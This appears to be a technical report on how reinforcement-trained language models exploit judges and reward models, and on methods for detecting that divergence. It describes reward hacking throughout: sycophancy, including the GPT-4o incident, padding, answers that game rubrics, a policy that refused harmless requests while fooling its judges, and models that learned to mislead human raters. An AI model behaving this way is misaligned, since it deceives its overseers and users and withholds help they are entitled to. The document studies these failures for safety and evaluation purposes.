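Most of these failures leave traces that can be detected without a judge. The checks below can run on every batch, except chrF, which needs a small fixed set of texts with reference translations.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Output language | Translations into another language; text left in the source language | Every error in text that is in the right language; a few foreign words in an otherwise correct sentence |
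| Length relative to the source | Large omissions, padding, translations written twice | Mistranslations of normal length; an omission offset by an invention |
| Untranslated or unaligned source words | Copied words, skipped content | Correct words in the wrong relation, such as a swapped subject and object |
| Repeated word sequences | Loops, a translation used as its own reference | Padding with new words |
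| chrF against references | Wrong language, heavy padding, widespread mistranslation | A lost "not"; failures in languages or text types outside the set |

Some of the checks also raise false alarms. A free translation of an idiom may leave several source words unaligned and score poorly on chrF, and a language detector may mistake a short Spanish sentence for Portuguese. It is therefore safer to compare each figure with the starting policy's than to expect zero. Even before reinforcement training, 7.67% of LLaMAX's outputs counted as wrong-language.

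Averages can hide severe failures. If one language pair out of a hundred switches entirely to the wrong language, the overall wrong-language rate rises by only one percentage point, so the rate is worth plotting for each pair. Similarly, if half the translations are 50% too long and the other half 50% too short, the average length is still correct.

Repetition needs its own check even when the reward includes word alignment, because the alignment formula counts pairs rather than distinct words. If the ten-word translation from the earlier example appeared twice and both copies aligned with the source, there would be 18 pairs and $F$ would be 36/30, or 1.2, compared with 0.90 for the single translation.

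A check that becomes part of the reward is also less useful as a check. Liu and colleagues used GlotLID both to reward the policy and to measure its wrong-language rate, so the 4.44% leaves out any wrong-language text that GlotLID can't recognise. A different detector would give a more independent figure. In one experiment, Wang, Meng and Zhou replaced the reward for good reasoning with a simple rule that gave no reward if the reasoning was shorter than 10 tokens. The rule failed because the policy satisfied it with stock sentences about needing to understand the text and then express it in fluent Chinese.

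None of the five checks is designed to detect a change of style. The classical Chinese translations were in the right language and did not necessarily repeat or omit anything. Once someone has read a few of them, classical expressions are easy to count at every checkpoint, but the fall in COMETKiwi scores prompted that reading.

### Where human raters and metrics disagree

COMETKiwi was useful as a warning in that run, but a poor guide to which model was better. Five people fluent in English and Chinese compared four systems on 200 passages from *Orbital*, a novel by Samantha Harvey. For each passage, they picked the best and worst translation. The human scores below are the share of times a system was picked as best minus the share of times it was picked as worst.

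| System | COMETKiwi | Accuracy of meaning (human) | Literary quality (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, supervised training | 77.40 | 0.001 | −0.120 |
| DeepTrans | 76.65 | 0.191 | 0.252 |
| DeepTrans before reinforcement training | 76.54 | −0.274 | −0.241 |
| DRT-14B, an earlier literary model | 70.99 | 0.082 | 0.109 |

Human raters ranked DRT-14B second, while COMETKiwi ranked it last by more than five points. COMETKiwi also gave DeepTrans nearly the same score before and after reinforcement training, although the human ratings showed a larger difference there than anywhere else in the table. The final model was clearly better than the one it started from, so the reward from DeepSeek-V3 had tracked a real improvement over the whole run. The raters did not see the step-300 version, so it is unclear whether quality fell during the classical phase or only the COMETKiwi score did.

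Human evaluators at WMT also disagreed with the metrics about the large Tower model. WMT's newer evaluation format is error span annotation (ESA), in which a human evaluator marks the faulty parts of a translation and then rates the whole from 0 to 100. This is quicker than MQM, which requires classifying every error.

Liu and colleagues adapted this format into a prompt for Gemini 3 Flash, which had access to a reference translation and returned only the overall score. They chose a Gemini model because that family had come first in the 2025 WMT competition for evaluation metrics. WALAR raised LLaMAX's average score from 57.25 to 67.03, just above the 66 that the prompt defines as a good translation with only minor issues.

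Native speakers also chose between translations from LLaMAX and from the WALAR-trained model. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred WALAR in 42% of cases and LLaMAX in 24%, and called the other 34% ties. From English to Kannada, they preferred WALAR in 51% of cases and LLaMAX in 10%. These results support the full reward over no reinforcement training. The raters did not compare the full reward with the version that had only the language check, where xCOMET and spBLEU disagreed.

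## Why is divergence harder to see in open-ended dialogue?

In open-ended dialogue, the length of a question doesn't determine how long the answer should be. A translation nearly three times as long as its source is almost certainly faulty, but a ten-word question about chest pain may need two sentences or two pages. In a medical training run by Mahmoud and colleagues, training nearly tripled the average answer's length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and comparing the answers with the questions could not show whether that was too long.

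In translation, the source text fixes the content, so a short script can look for added, missing or untranslated words. In open-ended dialogue, the prompt sets the topic but leaves most of the content to the policy. Suppose a user asks whether to take a job in another city. One good reply asks about money and family, another sets out the main considerations, and a third recommends accepting and explains why. These replies share few words, so if one of them were the reference, chrF would give the other two poor scores. MiniMax did use references for open-ended questions, but deciding whether a reply is better than the reference still requires a judge.

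A policy can exploit a dialogue judge with replies that are fluent, on topic and in the right language. These replies may differ from good ones only in having too much of something that good replies often have.

### Small preferences, large shifts

A judge that slightly overrates some feature can move a policy a long way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for replies that endorse a user's false belief, but the algebra holds for any feature that a reply either has or lacks. Suppose a share $p$ of the starting model's replies has the feature, and the judge scores those replies higher by $\Delta$ but otherwise treats the two groups alike. If training finds the best policy under a KL penalty, the share becomes

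$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta\Delta}}{p\,e^{\beta\Delta} + 1 - p},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation (the inverse of the penalty's weight). With $p = 0.2$ and $\Delta = 1$, the share rises from 20% to 40% at $\beta = 1$, 65% at $\beta = 2$ and 83% at $\beta = 3$. If only one reply in a thousand has the feature at the start, the strongest of these settings brings the share to just 2%. Training of this kind mostly amplifies habits that the starting model already has.

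### Length and formatting

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured several preferences using pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote each reply to exaggerate the feature, for instance by padding a concise answer. Seven judge models then chose between the two versions, as did three people per pair. Four judges were open reward models, and the others were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models picked the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the version with lists 89.5% of the time.

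Newer reward models can favor shorter answers over longer ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models three solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a correct one averaging 171 words, a wrong one of about the same length, and the correct one padded to 477 words. An older model scored the correct solution above the wrong one more often when the correct one was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, did so less often, and sometimes ranked a concise wrong solution above a wordy correct one. A developer therefore can't assume that a policy exploiting its judge will write longer replies.

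A reward model's measured length preference also depends on which replies are compared. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a published correction that lowered the average correlation between reward and length, computed across all prompts together, from 0.316 to 0.037. Among replies to the same prompt, however, all four newer reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. The same-prompt correlation matters more for training with GRPO, which compares replies to the same prompt.

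Length is also hard to separate from quality because the extra words sometimes contain the useful part of an answer, such as a caveat. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. The table compares results with no penalty and with the largest penalty, each averaged over four runs.

| Measure | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
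|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the policy expressed (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation moved from length to confident wording, another feature the reward model scores highly. The policy may also have lost accuracy because it used fewer words to work out its answers. Either way, a developer watching for long replies would have seen length fall and counted the run as a success.

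Formatting poses a different problem because people like it too. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs that tested lists, the lowest rate for any feature. When only one of two replies in the models' training data had structure, annotators picked it 65.5% of the time. This approval doesn't show that the lists helped. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, but *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that rich formatting and invented citations sway human judges as well as language models.

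The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance. Human ratings would help more with these two problems.

### Flattery and self-praise

Agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user is right, so Fein and colleagues isolated harmful agreement by keeping only questions that a reward model answered correctly by itself, then adding a suggested answer from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the five reward models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases. The one from the Allen Institute for AI favored correct suggestions 99.6% of the time and wrong ones 58% of the time. The researchers tried to remove the preference by deleting the direction in the model's internal activations that corresponded to agreement, but they could not reduce faulty agreement without losing helpful agreement or making something else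 worse.

Shapira and colleagues looked at whole replies instead. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 replies that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsing replies scored higher on average. They then applied best-of-$n$ sampling to a separate policy. Increasing $n$ made endorsement more common on the prompts where endorsing replies had scored higher, and rarer on the others. The overall rate of endorsement can therefore stay level while the policy gets worse on about a third of the prompts and better on the rest.

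In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, prompted judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it about as often as people did but still disagreed with them on many individual pairs, so a matching average is weak evidence that a judge shares human preferences.

Policies can also raise their scores by praising their own answers. Mahmoud and colleagues cite He and colleagues (2025), who saw policies write long evaluations of their own answers that fooled rubric graders. Mahmoud and colleagues give no rate for this, and the experiment with a planted bonus for self-praise shows only that a policy can learn the habit when a judge rewards it. There are firmer figures for a related bias, the preference for confident wording. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the reward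 models' accuracy at ranking them above wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Confidence helps a reader when the answer is right, and so does an account of how the model checked its work, so a rule that penalized either one outright would also remove good replies.

Some of these preferences come from people. Shapira and colleagues trace the reward for agreement to the human choices that reward models learn from, because a rater may find the agreeing reply kinder or may share the user's mistaken belief. The usual safeguard, checking that raters agree with each other, may not help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions can develop the same bias, in which case they will agree on the wrong reply.

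### Better by the rubric, worse overall

Rubrics seem like a solution because they replace a general impression with specific criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues tested how well they work. Their run with GPT-4o-mini had failed partly because the grader credited answers with things they did not contain. They repeated the run with GPT-OSS-120B, a far more accurate grader. Its scores stayed close to those of their three-judge panel, although the panel still rejected some of the criteria that GPT-OSS-120B newly credited.

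The panel's models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's, once with the rubrics and once without. With the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On 304 of the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, the majority verdict was for the trained model with the rubric and for the starting model without it. (Over those 432 prompts, the two preferences come to 86.3% and 82.2%, slightly different from the headline figures.)

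In the comparison without rubrics, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7. The last two columns repeat the exercise on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Before training | After training | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
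| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were lopsided. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a symptom or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Over training, answers satisfied more of the criteria for containing something (from 27.6% to 42.5%) but slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content (from 51.6% to 49.6%).

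A pass/fail criterion also stops penalizing mistakes after the first one. Suppose a rubric awards 100 points, 4 of them for a response with no incorrect medical statements. The response loses those 4 points for its first false claim and nothing for later ones. A policy that has already made one mistake can add ten doubtful claims and gain points whenever one of them matches another criterion.

A second rubric benchmark would not have exposed the problem. This policy's score on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.316. Different people wrote the two sets of rubrics, but both sets put most of their weight on things to include (76.1% in HealthBench).

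How much worse the answers became is less certain, because the instructions for the rubric-free comparison favoured short answers. Judges had to score an answer that listed many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, fully accurate one. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors (five or more false claims earned the lowest score), so an answer three times as long loses points even if the same fraction of its claims is wrong. That seems to be roughly what happened. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria for including things tended to contain more wrong claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of wrong claims hardly changed (−0.01).

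One extra false claim can still harm a patient, and a fall of nearly three points in conciseness is large. But no people took part in the comparison, and the effect was weaker on HealthBench, where the rubric verdict favoured the trained model on 68% of untied prompts and the holistic verdict favoured the starting model on 57%. Someone with a rare condition might well want the longer answer. In translation, a rater could settle a dispute over which answer is better by checking the source, but in open-ended dialogue it depends on what the developers want an answer to be.

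### GPT-4o in April 2025

A similar failure occurred in a deployed product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

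The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI thinks they probably amplified the shift. It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse. OpenAI does not say what the primary signal was or how it turned the ratings into a reward. Real users supplied some of the approval that training optimised for, so this was not purely a judge model's failure.

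Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. Users also seemed to like the new model in an A/B test, which gives the model to a small group and compares the results. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI put the positive results ahead of the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

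The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it partly measured the same thing as the reward. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, and the update had just added the same kind of rating to the reward. Using COMET to evaluate translations that COMET selected creates a similar problem. The test showed that users liked the replies, but not whether their approval still tracked quality.

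Divergence is harder to see when the harm builds up across conversations. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. One warm reply to a worried user may be good, so rating single replies can't capture the harm from a model that takes the user's side in every conversation.

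The testers were right, but "slightly off" is a vague warning, and OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. The company has since committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good.

### Translation and dialogue compared

The last row below is a judgement from the experiments so far, not a measured ranking.

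| | Translation | Open-ended dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | The source text, often with a reference | The prompt, which sets the topic but little of the content |
| Range of acceptable answers | Many wordings of one meaning | Many different contents, lengths and formats |
| Cheap mechanical checks | Output language, length relative to the source, unaligned words, repetition | Repetition; trends in length, lists, praise and hedging compared with the starting model |
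| Human rating protocol | Bilingual raters mark errors in the text (MQM, ESA) | Raters choose the better of two replies, or users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| Typical failure | Wrong language, copied source, added or missing content | Padded, overconfident or flattering replies |
| Most useful held-out evaluator | An overlap metric such as chrF for gross failures, bilingual raters for finer ones | Judges from other model families that don't see the rubric, plus questions with known answers |

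Some tasks combine checkable requirements with open-ended ones. In literary translation, the source fixes the meaning but leaves much of the style open. When DeepTrans drifted into classical Chinese, the mechanical checks for translation had little to detect, and another language-model judge rated the result favorably. The dispute was over style, as it can be in dialogue.

Dialogue often contains facts that a developer can check. A reply to a worried parent may include a paracetamol dose, which is right or wrong, and some reassurance, which is harder to grade. The developer can check facts like the dose by asking questions with known answers, and can test for flattery by adding a user's mistaken belief to those questions. But the format of the test affects what it can detect. In Lamparth and colleagues' runs with a length penalty, a developer who used only multiple-choice questions would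 have missed the loss of accuracy.

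## Can a stronger judge expose the divergence?

Developers can check a suspect judge against a stronger one that is held out of training. They save checkpoints of the policy at regular intervals, have each checkpoint answer the same prompts, and score the answers with both judges. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the held-out judge's scores level off or fall, the policy has probably learned to exploit the training judge.

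The held-out evaluator can be much too expensive to train with, because it grades far fewer answers. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge graded about a million answers (12,519 prompts, 16 answers to each, five passes through the data). Each of the three judges on their evaluation panel graded 300 answers at each of about 20 checkpoints, for a total of about 18,000 gradings, less than 2% of the training judge's total.

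The method depends on the held-out evaluator not sharing the training judge's mistakes. It worked well for Mahmoud and colleagues' weaker grader, but in another experiment from 2026, the policy fooled both judges.

### Wrong credits in medicine and science

Mahmoud and colleagues gave the panel the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training judge, so only the grader differed. Besides comparing average scores, they looked at what each stretch of training had taught the policy. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at one checkpoint but had not done so at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is

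$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that every panel member rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}.$$

Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria with weights 4, 2 and 2. All three panel members reject the first, two reject the second, and nobody rejects the third. Only the first counts as wrong because the panel must be unanimous, so the rate is 4/8, or 50%. A majority vote would also have counted the second, giving 75%.

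| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of the new credit the policy was getting. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise as the main 7-billion-parameter policy, about 25 percentage points.

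The rate can rise without an increase in wrong credits. If the wrong credits in each interval stayed at a weight of 39 while the correct ones fell from 61 to 21, the rate would also go from 39% to 65%. The policy would be making fewer real improvements but exploiting the judge no more than before. Plotting the amount of wrong credit next to the rate helps distinguish these cases. Mahmoud and colleagues report that wrong credits did increase in their runs as training went on.

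HealthBench provided a partly separate check, since its grader, GPT-4.1, was not on the panel. The weaker judge's policy peaked there within 100 steps of its best panel score, while the training judge's own score gave no reason to stop. With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score rose until about step 350 and then held roughly steady. (A signal computed from the policy's own probabilities, the self-internalization gap, also peaked close to the panel score.)

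### Three kinds of grading error

To find out what the training judges were getting wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 diagnose each of 53,447 wrong credits in one sentence and had a smaller model sort the diagnoses. The examples below are invented.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The rubric asks for the maximum dose and a warning not to exceed it; the answer gives only the dose |
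| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The rubric asks for advice to see a doctor; the answer only mentions that lasting pain can be serious |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The rubric asks for a warning about liver damage; the answer warns of side effects in general |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Those proportions also hardly changed during training or between medicine and science. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the difficulty of rubric grading rather than from weaknesses particular to one model. If so, the panel members probably make some of them too, and the exploitation rate can't count a wrong credit that even one panel member also accepts.

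Medical and science experts had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or not met, and their verdicts can be used to measure how much better the panel was. The right-hand column gives the macro-F1 score, which accounts for missed and false verdicts for both "met" and "not met" (100 is perfect).

| Grader | Agreement with the panel's majority, medicine / science | Macro-F1 against human experts, medicine / science |
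|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% / 75.8% | 76.3 / 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% / 92.1% | 80.2 / 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | | 79.7–80.9 / 79.4–81.3 |

GPT-OSS-120B graded as well as the panel members when measured against the experts' labels. The "stronger" judges in its runs were therefore checking a judge about as good as they were, so the close agreement between them is less reassuring than it looks. GPT-4o-mini was only about four to seven points behind the panel members, a gap too small to suggest an exploitation rate of 65% or 75%.

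The experts had graded ordinary answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, but the exploitation rate covers answers that a policy learned to write for a particular judge. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once per setting, so the exact percentages could change with another random seed.

### A policy that fooled both judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two types of judge. Like Gao and colleagues in the original overoptimisation study, they chose a large model as the gold standard and trained smaller judges on its verdicts. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, which Mahmoud and colleagues also used as their stronger training judge. The smaller judges were Qwen3 models that scored answers from 0 to 9.

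Non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately, while reasoning judges, which had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, wrote out an assessment first. Liu and colleagues then trained three small policies for up to 1,200 steps with these judges' scores as the reward, and had the gold judge score the checkpoints.

Training with non-reasoning judges produced the familiar divergence. Most policies ended up with the maximum reward of 9, while their gold scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. Neither did a KL penalty at any of the four weights tested.

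With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising along with the reward. It rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Anyone comparing the two curves would have concluded that these judges had solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues then read about 100 outputs from the policy trained from Llama 3.1 8B. Throughout, the policy refused harmless requests and surrounded the refusals with text that led a judge to accept them as correct. The judge already had instructions to mark down anything written to win a high score, and further changes aimed at this trick failed to stop it.

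A different benchmark didn't expose the trick either. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and o4-mini (79.8%), both far more capable models. It did less well on the hard prompts, with 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two sets, again by writing for the judge. (The policies that started from Qwen models did not reach this level with the scoring judges, so the outcome depends on the policy as well.)

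Part of the explanation is probably that the gold judge was not independent of the reward. The reasoning judges were trained on its written assessments and may have picked up its blind spots, and a policy that exploits those will score well with both. In support of this, when Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without access to the gold judge's reasoning, the policies' gold scores again diverged from the reward.

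That does not explain why GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also overrated the outputs. Language-model judges may share this weakness, but GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models. Arena-Hard can also use Gemini 2.5 as its judge, but Liu and colleagues preferred GPT-4.1 because its results were more reproducible. It is still unknown whether a judge from another developer would have overrated the same outputs.

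### Why a test before training did not help

A developer choosing a judge would normally measure its agreement with a trusted evaluator on a fixed set of outputs. Liu and colleagues did this for all their judges. The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score while training policies |
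|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.82 | diverged from the reward |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.72 | diverged from the reward |
| 4B, reasoning, no access to the gold judge's reasoning | 85.10 | diverged from the reward |
| 8B, reasoning, no access to the gold judge's reasoning | 85.99 | diverged from the reward |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.94 | rose with the reward |
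| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.34 | rose with the reward |

The judge with the highest agreement, 89.72, produced a divergence. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point in agreement, but their gold curves went in opposite directions. One of the rising curves belonged to the policy that refused harmless requests, so the test before training did not predict that failure either.

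In a mathematics experiment, a more accurate judge was easier to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small Qwen policy with judges that compare its answers with a reference. Before training, one judge had an accuracy of 0.979, and the model it was fine-tuned from had 0.933. On hard problems, the policy learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one run.

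The accuracy test had missed that a judge may mark an answer correct even when it contains no mathematics. The more accurate judge accepted one such answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other judge. Untrained policies almost never write such answers (Lyu and colleagues found 19 among 174,760), so these answers have almost no effect on a judge's measured accuracy. But one that the judge accepts can be enough for a policy in training to raise its score without solving the problems.

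Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the policy to produce such answers occasionally, because otherwise it would have found too few to learn from in a run of that size. Their result shows how a judge can be right about nearly all existing outputs and still be a poor reward, but because of this fine-tuning, it doesn't show how often a more accurate judge does worse in ordinary training.

### What human raters miss

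People noticed at once what gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 had missed, which suggests using human raters to settle such cases. But a policy can also learn to write wrong answers that people accept. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence of this. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward imitates human ratings.

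They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and one on ratings for this task. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, which resembled how people checked the code. Evaluators then had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, without knowing which version of the model had written it.

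| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so human approval had diverged from quality, as a judge model's score can. The evaluators were not careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. The trained model's programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs could be misled in the same way.

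Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously criticized the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after reviewing its code and rerunning part of it. In the question-answering experiments, the software had cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions no longer had a determinable answer. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could reward a convincing argument but could not check whether the answer was right.

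When they reran the experiment with the general reward model, the policy chose the same option, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. Counting its answers would have revealed a problem. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but truncated passages, the policy learned little, although its accuracy did not fall.

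According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen defended the missing passage by saying that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. The critics reply that those judges had other aids for checking an argument, and that the 2024 paper doesn't mention the restriction.

The criticism is convincing about ordinary training. A policy that can't find the right answer, and whose judge can't recognise it, has little to learn except persuasion. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, retested only one of the three settings, and do not dispute that optimising for human approval can encourage misleading answers. The error in the code also doesn't change the fact that the evaluators accepted well over half of the trained policies' wrong answers to the questions.

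The three-minute limit surely contributed, because a typical passage was about 5,000 tokens long. Few people can read that much in three minutes, let alone check an argument against it. Human raters are a much better standard when they have the time and material to check an answer. The bilingual raters in the translation studies, for example, had the source text.

### When agreement between evaluators is evidence

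Agreement between a training judge and a held-out evaluator is evidence of improvement only if the evaluator would have disagreed about a bad run. Suppose the training judge's score rises in 100 hypothetical runs, and the policy really improves in 60 of them. A good evaluator's score rises in 57 of those 60 runs and in 4 of the other 40, so when its score rises, there is a 93% chance (57 out of 61) that the policy really improved. If the evaluator shares many of the training judge's errors, its score might rise in 28 of the 40 bad runs, which would lower the chance to 67% (57 out of 85).

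A flat or falling score would come from a bad run 92% of the time with the good evaluator and 80% of the time with the related one, so it is informative in both cases. Even a closely related evaluator is therefore worth running, provided that people take a flat or falling score seriously and don't treat a rising score as strong evidence of a good run.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the standard. To estimate how many independent judges the panel was worth, Kohli used

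$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have left fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, against a prediction of 99.99% for independent judges.

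A three-judge panel with the same average correlation would be worth 1.68 independent votes. The least correlated pair among the nine judges had a correlation of 0.161, so those two are worth 1.72. Two well-chosen judges can therefore be slightly better than three average ones, though choosing them takes human labels. Kohli's judges graded existing sentences, whereas a policy in training moves towards outputs that its judge overrates, so agreement between judges on those outputs may be worth even less.

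The evaluator's model family still matters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judges favour models similar to themselves, even after accounting for ability, and that the errors of more capable models overlap more. The newest model from the training judge's own developer is therefore a risky choice of evaluator. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel included models from three developers, but one of them, GPT-5.4, came from OpenAI, as did both training judges. Because one member's acceptance is enough to keep a criterion from counting as exploited, any leniency GPT-5.4 shared with the training judges would have lowered the exploitation rate. Reporting each member's rejections separately would show whether this happened.

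Changing the evaluator's instructions is a different test from changing the model. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of judges reversed its preference when the same judges no longer had the rubric. But different instructions alone are not enough to expose the divergence. The Llama policy that Liu and colleagues trained to get high scores from a judge still did well on Arena-Hard, which has its own prompts and compares answers in pairs.

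The remaining option is to read some of the outputs. A handful is enough to reveal a habit as widespread as the Llama policy's refusals. If a habit appears in one output out of 20, a reader has a 64% chance of seeing it in 20 randomly chosen outputs and a 95% chance in 60. A false claim in a fluent answer is harder to recognise. To catch one, the reader needs more than three minutes, along with the source passage, a reference or working tests.

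## Which warning signs need no stronger judge?

Reading outputs carefully takes hours, and a panel of strong judges costs money at every checkpoint. Training produces evidence that is quicker and cheaper to collect: the probabilities that the policy assigns to its own answers, the numbers inside a reward model, and the log of prompts, outputs and scores. These data don't measure quality, so a signal drawn from them can be trusted only as far as it has been tested. Some tests used runs that went wrong on their own, and others used runs in which researchers had planted a flaw in the judge.

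### A distance with a destination

KL divergence from the starting model needs no judge, but it doesn't show whether the policy has improved. Mahmoud and colleagues instead measure KL divergence to the answers that the same policy writes when it can read the rubric. They call this distance the self-internalization gap.

During training, the judge receives the rubric and the policy receives only the user's question. If training works, the policy should learn to write, from the question alone, roughly what it would write with the rubric in front of it. Measuring this at a checkpoint takes three steps:

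1. Put the rubric in the policy's system prompt, with instructions to follow the criteria without mentioning them, and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Compute the log-probability that the policy assigns to each answer, once with the rubric in the prompt and once with only the question, and divide both by the number of tokens.
3. Subtract the with-rubric figure from the question-only figure, and average over all 3,000 answers.

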